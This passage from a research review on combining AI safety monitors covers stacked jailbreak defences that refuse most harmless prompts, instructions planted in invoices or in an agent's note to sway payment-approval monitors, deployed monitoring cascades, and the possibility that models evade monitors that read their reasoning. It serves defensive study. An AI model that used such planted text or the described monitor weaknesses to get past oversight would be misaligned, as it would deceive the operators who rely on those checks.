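With every combination held to 1%, no pair under the any-flag rule beat the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs, and all seven monitors together missed 184 requests. Karne's requests were not adjusted to any monitor, so combining monitors can add little even when no one is trying to evade them.

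### Refusals created by stacking

The full seven-layer stack around Vicuna refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts. The predicted number was 60, based on how many prompts at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. Every safeguard had let the other 23 through when tested alone. On 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a prediction of about 90%.

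Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to safeguards that change how the model answers. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator then sends the model several altered copies of the input. With both safeguards in place, the system may refuse a harmless prompt that it would answer with either one alone.

Long, Wang and colleagues, in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, separate defences into those that make a model refuse more requests of every kind and those that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Stacking several of the first kind is likely to block many more harmless requests while catching few more harmful ones. Against the first adversary, the guard alone let through 3% of attempts and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding six layers cut successful attempts to 2% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 83%.

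Something similar happens to agents. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of 13 defences against instructions planted in the data that an agent reads. Without defences, the agent completed 80% of its harmless tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. With one stack of four defences, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 5% of its harmless tasks, and an agent that does so little is hard to misuse.

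The researchers examined the 38 harmless tasks that failed under this stack and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence could remove text that a later defence needed as evidence that an action was justified. Fixing such interactions raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded.

A pair of defences did much better, with the agent completing 77.5% of tasks and 0.4% of attacks getting through. But those attacks were not adapted to the defences. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each complete stack, 8% succeeded against the pair and 8% against the four-defence stack, which shared no defences with the pair and made the agent nearly useless.

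### How far the results apply

Alotaibi and Ahmed worked with two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, so their results may not carry over to current systems, such as the one Anthropic has paid people to attack. The experiment used only 100 requests and one exchange per attempt. The guard's 3% represents nine successes in 300 attempts.

The grading was noisy too. The main grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgements of the same text, and a second grader agreed with it on only 78% to 87% of sampled answers from Vicuna. One of the researchers labelled 618 mostly difficult answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with the graders' 402. Errors of this size can't explain the drop from 74% to 3%, but they could hide or create small differences between the other safeguards. No pair clearly exceeded the control, even when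 the human labels were substituted where available.

The adjustable safeguards all used one threshold setting, meant to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. At that setting, several of them almost never acted under attack, though they might contribute more if an operator accepted more false alarms. The setting also transferred poorly to the main test, where the middle probe blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

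The method also works badly for strong safeguards, because it measures how failures correlate and strong safeguards rarely fail. The first adversary succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests against the unprotected Llama-2, and the three estimates of the control there ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. This kind of test could therefore miss a serious weakness shared by two monitors that each stop nearly everything.

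### What a defender of layering can still claim

The study's best argument for layering is that the most effective safeguard changed with the adversary. The guard was by far the best against the first adversary, and the refusal-priming prompt was the best against the second. An operator who can't predict the attacker's approach therefore has a reason to use more than one safeguard. The operator can only learn how much protection the combination gives, and how many harmless requests it refuses, by testing it.

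Outside an attack, the case is stronger for combining monitors that work in very different ways. Yang found that only 1.3% of the actions that should have been blocked got past both the rule layer and one language-model judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. When two judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the expected rate.

The sample was too small to establish that the rules and the judge fail independently. On a third-party collection where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between the misses of a rule layer and those of a judge was about midway between the level expected from independent failures and complete overlap.

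Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang also warns that these results offer no assurance against an attacker who knows the rules and targets the cases that both layers miss.

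## Monitors that approve an agent's actions from shared evidence

If three strong language models must approve a payment to a supplier and all read the same invoice e-mail, an attacker who replaces the bank account in that e-mail fools all three. If three cheaper models instead read different records (the invoice, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal), the forged invoice fools only the model that reads it, and the other two catch the fraud. Zanolini uses this comparison to distinguish joint failures caused by related models from those caused by shared evidence. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that in either case a large majority may reflect a single mistake.

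Financial controls have long compared separate records, for example by matching an invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received. The AI monitor designs that Zanolini reviewed usually give every monitor the same record of the agent's work.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated three reviewers judging unsafe changes to a computer system, where each change needed two approvals. Three different models reading one faulty source approved 96.8% of the unsafe changes, compared with 97.3% for three copies of one model. Three copies of one model reading three separate sources, one of them faulty, approved 6.7%. The simulation used no actual language models, and He and Yu set how often a reviewer errs after reading faulty evidence, so the figures illustrate their argument but don't test it. They also prove that adding reviewers without requiring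 more approvals can't increase the number of separate faults needed to get an unsafe change through.

### Listing which monitors may fail together

Zanolini uses a method from distributed computing, which studies how networked computers can agree on a result when some of them fail. The designer lists the sets of machines that may fail together, such as all the machines on one power supply, instead of assuming that any two or three may fail. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) credits Malkhi and Reiter with the theory of how to reach decisions from such a list.

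An approval rule is safe if it never lets a bad action through and live if it never blocks a good one. Requiring every monitor to approve makes the rule as safe as possible, but an attacker can then block a correct payment by persuading just one monitor to reject it.

Given a list of the sets of monitors that one attack could fool together, the system approves an action only if the monitors that approved it don't all belong to one listed set. At least one of them was then not fooled by the attack, and it would not have approved a fraud.

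Zanolini's example is a grid of nine monitors, made from three model families that each read three sources. The attacker can fool every monitor of one family and every reader of one source:

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Family B | fooled | right | right |
| Family C | fooled | right | right |

Five of the nine are wrong, so a majority vote approves the fraud. Requiring six approvals would stop it. But if the attacker uses the same power to block a correct payment, only four monitors approve, and the payment fails.

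The rule based on the list approves a payment unless one family and one source together cover all the approvers, meaning that each approver belongs to that family or uses that source. The five fooled monitors can be covered this way, so the rule blocks the fraud. The four that still approve the correct payment come from two families and two sources. One family and one source cover at most three of them, so the payment goes through. Even three approvals are enough under this rule if they come from three different families and three different sources.

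Voting still fails here if some monitors get more weight than others. There are nine possible attacks, and each monitor is fooled in five of them, so the average attack fools monitors with five-ninths of the total weight. At least one attack therefore fools monitors with five-ninths or more. Refusing the fraud in that attack requires a threshold above the fooled monitors' weight, but the remaining monitors have at most four-ninths and can't reach it.

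The gap closes on larger grids. With four families and four sources, an attack fools seven of sixteen monitors, and a simple majority gets both cases right.

### Twelve monitors and three records

To test whether real monitors fail like the grid, Zanolini built twelve by pairing each of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each of three sources. The payments and vendors were fictional. Each monitor read the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's note justifying it, and one source. The attacker could forge a source, plant text in one, or put text in the agent's note, which all twelve monitors read. Some attacks aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct payment refused.

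Zanolini pre-registered both the pilot and the confirmation, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the results. In the pilot, the list gave, for each attack, the set of monitors it fooled on at least half of 20 payments. Two of these sets together contained all twelve monitors. In that case the classical theory allows no rule that is both safe and live, because the same pattern of approvals could come from a fraud that one set wrongly approved or from a correct payment that the other set wrongly refused. The planned follow-up stopped there, as the study's own criterion required.

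But attacks had only made those two sets of monitors refuse correct payments, never approve fraudulent ones. Zanolini therefore split the list in two, one for sets that wrongly approved payments and one for sets that wrongly refused them. A safe and live rule exists if no pairing of a set from the first list with a set from the second includes every monitor. Because this idea came from the pilot's data, the confirmation tested it on 6,560 new cases with new payments and attacks.

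In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, all the monitors that wrongly approved had read the same source. This is partly a result of the design, since a forged invoice can't mislead a monitor that never sees it. The agent's note was a more informative test because it could have misled all twelve monitors. No text in the note made its target model approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that text.

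Models that obeyed planted text more readily also wrongly refused more payments. Zanolini tested 38 blocking texts, each aimed at one or two model families. Whatever the target, all 38 made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, the smallest of the four. When Zanolini hid the agent's note from the monitors, no blocking text raised any family's refusal rate by more than five percentage points.

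Sharing a source predicted joint refusals much better than sharing a family (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.17), contrary to Zanolini's prediction that monitors of the same family would tend to refuse together. One likely reason is that a forged record also makes the monitors that read it refuse correct payments, because the details no longer match.

### Counting sources instead of votes

If wrong approvals stay within one source, the rule can simply be to approve an action when the approving monitors have read at least two sources. Zanolini compared this two-source rule with others on attacks that were not used to choose the rules' settings. Where possible, the settings had to keep approved frauds to 1% or less on the attacks that were used.

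| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best vote count (weighted by accuracy) | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any five of twelve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| The grid rule (one family plus one source) | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Majority | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

Most of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so all of these rules would block fewer in ordinary use. An unweighted vote does badly because a forged invoice can lead four monitors to approve wrongly, so the vote must require at least five approvals. A text that gets several monitors to refuse can then easily leave too few approvals for a correct payment. The two-source rule can approve a payment even if only two monitors still approve it. The grid rule blocks many more payments because it also guards against a whole family of models approving a fraud, which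 never happened in this test.

The gap between the two-source rule and the best vote was 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini also ran four tests that each left all the attacks on one family out of the data used to choose the settings. The gap in those tests was 3.6 to 5.3 points, and in three of them it was below the five points that Zanolini had set in advance as a useful difference.

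The two-source rule is also sensitive to chance errors. Once a forged invoice has fooled the four monitors that read it, one stray approval from any of the other eight lets the fraud through. If each of the eight erred independently on 1% of frauds, at least one would err on 7.7% of them. Such errors were rare here partly because Zanolini improved the monitors' instructions before the attacks began. Under the original instructions, the Llama monitor reading the vendor record approved 6 of 20 frauds that involved no attack on the monitors. Requiring two approvers beyond the readers of any one source removed the stray approvals in the confirmation but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

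### The failed worst-case test and the rule engine

The confirmation also tested whether any rule over the twelve monitors could withstand every attack it included, and none could. One blocking text aimed at Gemma made ten monitors refuse at least half of the correct payments. The other two, the Qwen and Gemma monitors, both read the invoice, so a forged invoice could make them both approve a fraud. When only those two approve, a rule can't distinguish a correct payment from a fraud. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did.

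The two-source rule performed better in practice than the worst case suggests. Most of the ten monitors still approved some of the payments, so a payment could often get approval from a second source. Under the most damaging of the 84 attack conditions for each rule, the two-source rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the best vote blocked 60%, and a majority vote blocked 100%.

A planned second test added a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's details with the company's vendor record. Planted text has no effect on it, and only a forged vendor record can fool it. Under the attack that had left two invoice readers, the rule engine also approved, so the approvals came from two sources. The condition for a safe and live rule then held for every measured attack. In this pool, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

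One rule engine isn't always enough. Suppose a rule engine checks the vendor record and two language models check the invoice and the portal. If planted text persuades both models to refuse a correct payment, only the rule engine approves. If an attacker instead forges the vendor record to support a fraud, again only the rule engine approves. Whatever the operator decides for that pattern will be wrong in one of the two cases. Two rule engines on different records and one language model avoid the problem, because any single forgery or planted text leaves two approvals from two sources. Withstanding an attacker who can forge one record and persuade every language model at once takes three monitors that planted text can't persuade, on three independent records.

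Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could do this job without a language model if every source were a structured table. Here, only the vendor record was structured. Someone or something has to read the e-mail and the web page, and a payment that matches every record may still be a duplicate. Fixed rules can also be too rigid. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, tested a monitor whose rules covered approved vendors, known accounts and a spending cap. It let through up to 18% of the attacks that stayed within its rules, and it refused every legitimate payee that was not already on its list.

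None of these monitors can detect a request that should never have been made. If an attacker takes over an employee's account and orders a payment that matches every record, all of them will approve it.

### Frontier models as approval monitors

Zanolini also ran 340 of the pilot's cases on larger models, without pre-registration. As with the small models, a forged source fooled every model that read it and no others. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored all the planted text, and Gemini 4 Argon ignored all but one instance. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much easier to influence, so size didn't predict resistance to planted text. Text in the agent's note made DeepSeek-V3.2 refuse 45% of the correct payments that the text targeted, and planted text in a source made it approve 42% of the frauds it was shown with that source.

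With Opus and Astra, requiring approvals from two sources gave the same results as requiring approvals from a majority, and neither rule made an error. With three DeepSeek monitors, even the best usable rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments. So the two-source rule helps most when planted text can persuade some of the monitors but not all of them.

Nearly all of these attacks were written for the small models, so the low error rates are less reassuring. Zanolini tailored attacks only to Opus. In the strongest attempt, none of the 640 verdicts was wrong.

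In a weaker attempt, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a stray line suggesting that someone had tried to tamper with it, although the line gave no instruction. The other three models refused none. These refusals come only from readers of the suspicious source, so the two-source rule can still approve the payment. If both the invoice and the portal looked tampered with, their readers each refused 30% of correct payments independently, and a rule engine checked the vendor record, the two-source rule would still approve 91% of correct payments. Requiring all three approvals would approve 49%.

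### How many sources are independent?

Zanolini found only one system that didn't give every monitor the same evidence. In that system, by Pandey and colleagues, one language model reads each document separately, and a program compares the results. They tested five models, each on 80 cases in which five documents supported a payment. In 54 of those cases, an attacker had corrupted one of the documents. When the models read all the documents together, four of the five made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked cases. When they read the documents separately, the program approved no wrong payments. Because the same model reads all five documents, a systematic reading error could still affect every result.

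Pandey and colleagues count sources by how many separate organisations or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If one government's sanctions list just copies a United Nations list, the two count as one source, because corrupting the United Nations list is enough to remove both.

By this measure, independent evidence is scarce. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, about 15% were listed by three or more separate authorities, and roughly three quarters by only one. The 15% is an upper bound on how many had three independent sources, since separate authorities may rely on the same information. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so no package had three independent records.

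A two-source rule is much more useful with three independent sources than with the minimum of two. If there are only two, a corrupted source can't cause a wrong approval on its own, but it can block every correct one. A third source lets the two uncorrupted ones still approve. Some facts, such as a new supplier's bank account, may have only one source. Pandey and colleagues prove that if an attacker could corrupt that source, no rule can make it safe to act on without something the operator trusts outright, such as a list of accounts verified in advance.

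### Judgements with no record to check

A monitor that decides whether a text is harmful usually has only the text to go on. All the monitors in the pool then share one source, so a rule that requires two sources would never approve anything. Hiding the attacker's words worked for payments because the monitors could decide from the other fields, but here the monitors have to judge the words themselves.

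Wrong approvals could also spread to the whole pool of monitors when none has a separate record to contradict a persuasive text. Zanolini's attacks rarely persuaded a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment that its own record contradicted. But Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text made monitors of coding agents let harmful actions pass, and the same text also worked on other monitors.

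More discussion among the monitors doesn't supply the missing evidence. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat debate whether a passage supported a claim. Their second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round, and they got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version of the prompts Ji tried. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had one model propose findings from fixed evidence and another audit them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's.

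The theory also sets a stricter condition for judgements, where correct monitors can disagree. For a factual check, no two of the listed sets may together contain all the monitors, and for a judgement, no three may. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) sets out the same three-set condition for networks of computers. If any one monitor may fail, a judgement needs at least four monitors, compared with three for a factual check. Zanolini did not test judgements, and expects the payment results to carry over mainly to similar actions, such as refunds, changes of address and requests for access.

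Some judgements involve facts that a monitor can check against other sources. If an agent wants to send a customer an offer, for example, a rule engine can check the customer's consent and the price against company records, so the language models only have to judge the wording. In Zhou and Lin's fact-checking test, trusted references also eliminated the false claims that all three models accepted.

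For the part that remains a judgement, an operator can keep separate lists of the monitors that pass the same harmful texts and those that block the same harmless ones. These lists need continued testing, as Zanolini's results show. None of the blocking texts in the confirmation made Gemma refuse half of the correct payments, but one left over from the pilot did, and it also worked on Qwen and Ministral. A list built from known attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on how many monitors can fail together.

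## Monitors in deployed systems

Nobody knows in advance which outputs in real traffic are unsafe, so developers have to rely on indirect measures of how well a deployed monitor works. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures based on traffic volume, another model's verdicts, and attacks by invited testers. None of these figures gives the share of unsafe outputs that a monitor catches in use.

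### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes an ensemble that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, but some harmful replies look harmless without the prompt. The newer monitors read each reply together with the conversation that led to it:

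1. A probe reads Claude's activations and scores every exchange while Claude is writing.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too.
3. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's, and blocks the reply if the total is too high.

The probe's score still counts toward the final decision here, unlike in an ordinary cascade, where the second stage decides alone. The scores are logits, or logarithms of the odds that an exchange is harmful, so 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means 95% and −1 means 27%. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2, or a 77% probability that the exchange is harmful.

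The probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge a reply that Claude hasn't finished. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave most weight in training to the stretches that it scored as most harmful. This gives the harmless opening little influence on training, while still heavily penalizing a confident false alarm anywhere in a safe exchange. A probe trained without these two changes let through the most attacks.

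The probe needs almost no compute. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this design would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### Why the probe adds more than a second text classifier

The researchers compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had tried to get weapons information. The classifiers had not been trained on any of these exchanges. The monitors were the probe, the Haiku classifier and another text classifier about a third of Haiku's size. The researchers set thresholds so that each monitor and each pair of monitors refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

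The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly. All the combinations refused the same share of ordinary WildChat conversations, so the better pair's advantage didn't come from flagging more of them, a common flaw in studies that add monitors.

The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the monitors' scores agreed. Averaging works better when errors are less correlated, and on the attack data, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with Haiku's than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other.

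Both text classifiers are language models that take the same text as input and were trained on the same kind of examples, so their similar mistakes aren't surprising. The probe was also trained on that kind of example, but its input is the activations of Claude, the model under attack. Plausibly, it makes different mistakes because Claude has to interpret a request before answering, and its activations may reveal a meaning that a separate classifier misses. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of text answers but never mixed the two, so this result is more direct evidence that mixing them helps.

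The correlation analysis doesn't show how much of the gain comes from different errors, because it compares scores rather than mistakes. The probe was also a better monitor than the smaller text classifier and nearly as good as Haiku, so it would have been the better partner even if its errors had been just as correlated. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they used to measure success, though equal weights worked almost as well for the winning pair.

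The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The attacks in this comparison came from an existing collection, so none were designed to evade the probe. This matters because Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes gave little protection once an adversary adapted to them.

### Traffic and red-teaming results

The finished system did face people who could adapt to it. The table compares it with three earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

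| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure of a fortyfold reduction in compute compares the last system with the second, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

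The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged in a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the monitors scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. The traffic wasn't labeled, but because nearly all of it is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 0%, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the harmful traffic the system catches.

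The paper also compares the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 classifiers, which suggests that refusals fell by about 87%. But when the paper tested the older design itself, the rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The new design's main advantage is therefore that it uses less compute.

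Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no single technique that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. The rate of serious vulnerabilities was the lowest of the four systems, but the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between campaigns.

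Participants in the text cascade's bounty programme had found no technique that got answers to every question at the equivalent standard for that system. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found techniques that worked across the questions. So 1,736 hours without such a discovery is good evidence that attacks take a lot of work, but weaker evidence that none exist.

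### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic's weapons classifiers cover a narrow set of harms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that covers misuse more generally. After each reply, Claude receives a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude doesn't have to read it again. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the extra computing is less than 2%.

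On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between two models.

Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of unsafe conversations and never flags a safe one. Self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations the classifier catches, or 62% of all unsafe conversations. It may also catch some, all or none of the 20% that the classifier misses, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. If the classifier's verdicts serve as the labels, each of those extra catches counts as a false positive, while an unsafe conversation that both models miss counts as a correct pass and doesn't lower the score.

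The way Anthropic trained Claude for this task makes shared errors more likely. According to 凤凰网, Claude first learned from assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was then rewarded partly for giving priorities close to that model's. If the stronger classifier makes the same errors as Claude Mythos Preview, Claude may have learned them too, and they would count as successes in the agreement figure.

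Agreement between monitors is still useful for deciding whether a cheap one can replace an expensive one. Here the cheap monitor catches most of what the expensive one catches, including nearly all of the most important cases. Detection also seems to depend on the model's ability. In a test of four model sizes, again at a 1% false positive rate, detection rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell, which suggests that Claude wasn't just recognising familiar cases.

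A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for automatic blocking, because it would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Blocking also wouldn't stop most attackers. When the researchers tested self-assessment as a real-time filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. A block also shows attackers which message triggered it, so they can try again.

Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Grouping helps most with repeated misuse. If a monitor had an independent 30% chance of catching each harmful conversation, a customer who had ten of them would get at least one flag 97% of the time. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a customer with 100 harmless conversations would also get at least one flag 63% of the time, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse.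 Grouping doesn't help if the same trick makes Claude misjudge all ten harmful conversations.

The misuse that self-assessment uncovered is better evidence of its value than the agreement figures. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The examples in 凤凰网 include more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

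These discoveries show that the older monitors missed a great deal and that the newer one fails on at least partly different cases. They can't show how much still gets past every monitor.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade of two monitors. A fast classifier first decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous enough to block. The cascade checks every user message, every call the agent makes to an outside tool and every final answer.

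| Stage | Question | Test cases | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic classifier | Is this about biology? | Content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Is it dangerous? | Hard cases with labels from biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The first stage recognises 96% of biology content, whether or not it is dangerous, and OpenAI had set the threshold to catch at least 95%. The second stage, a reasoning model, scored 83.8% on hard cases, which were borderline content and successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. It may do better on the dangerous content it usually receives.

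Multiplying the two rates gives 80%, but that would be the cascade's detection rate only if both rates applied to the same dangerous content. The first stage might pass more than 96% of openly dangerous biology content to the second stage, and a smaller share of disguised content.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reused these monitors and repeated the earlier figures without measuring them again, but it did check the monitors against new attacks. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 successful ones. OpenAI sorted the submissions into six groups and examined ten from each. The monitors would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two had counted as successes only because of grading errors.

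Catching 58 out of 58 attacks rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 5%. That figure is correct only if the attacks are independent. If the ten attacks in each group are so similar that the monitor would catch all or none of them, the sample amounts to six cases, and catching all six rules out only miss rates above 39%.

Outside testers had mixed results against OpenAI's later safeguards. OpenAI reports that persistent experts could get dangerous biological answers from GPT-5.5, but that the monitor caught the high-priority ones. The cybersecurity safeguards, which use a similar cascade, did worse at first. The UK AI Security Institute found a technique, after six hours of expert work, that succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

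OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two changes relevant to whether safeguards fail together. The first stage now includes classifiers that read activations as well as ones that read text, and content goes to the second stage if any of them flags it, so the first stage is less likely to let something dangerous through unexamined. OpenAI also trains the classifiers separately from training Astra to refuse dangerous biological requests, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training removes one shared cause of failure, but measuring how often the safeguards still fail together requires testing both on the same cases.

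In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These rates include both the model's own refusals and the monitors' blocks, so they can't be credited to the monitors alone.

### Monitoring agents for misalignment

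OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data or sending private files elsewhere. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation while the agent works, and it can pause or end the conversation if it detects something serious. Some damage may already have happened by then. Coverage depends on how customers connect to the model. Some requests include nothing that links them to each other, so the monitor can check each one but can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically.

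Before the release, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

A model can get fewer flags by misbehaving less or by leaving less evidence for the monitor to find. OpenAI acknowledges that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Suppose every flag was correct, but the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. The true number of cases would then be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, a small improvement. Other tests in the card also point to better behaviour by Astra, so the real difference is probably larger, but the flag counts don't show how large it is.

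Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. An appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of Claude. Most of this monitoring happens after the fact, though some measures block actions. Anthropic doesn't claim that its safeguards would reliably contain a badly misaligned model. It rates harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and relies more on the argument that such misalignment is very unlikely.

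METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, drew on non-public material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review assessed Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The review covers a different risk from the misalignment argument in the August report, so it isn't evidence of how well Anthropic's monitoring works.

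### Estimating the misses that nobody sees

Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million outputs and reviewers confirm that 100 of those are unsafe. The monitor's detection rate is 100% if it missed nothing and 10% if it missed another 900 unsafe outputs, but its log is the same in both cases. Adding monitors reduces the number of misses, but the combined log still omits any unsafe output that all of them miss.

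The most direct remedy is to have people audit a random sample of the outputs that passed. If reviewers read *n* passed outputs and find nothing unsafe, they can be 95% confident that the unsafe share is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out rare violations takes a large sample.

Operators can save effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 of a million passed outputs scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find five unsafe, which suggests about 50 in that group. They also read 1,000 of the remaining 990,000, which the monitor passed confidently, and find none unsafe. That group could still contain almost 3,000 unsafe outputs, so the audit is least informative about the monitor's most confident mistakes.

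A model can check far more conversations than people can. The Next Web reports an example in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's biological classifiers had not been running on conversations with its contractors, so those conversations had no flags to review. The company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

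The audit made up for a monitor that was switched off, but it couldn't count the unsafe conversations that Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only conversations it had flagged. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would have helped, but even if staff had read 3,000 and found nothing unsafe, the unsafe share could still have been as high as 0.1%, or 133,000 of the 133 million.

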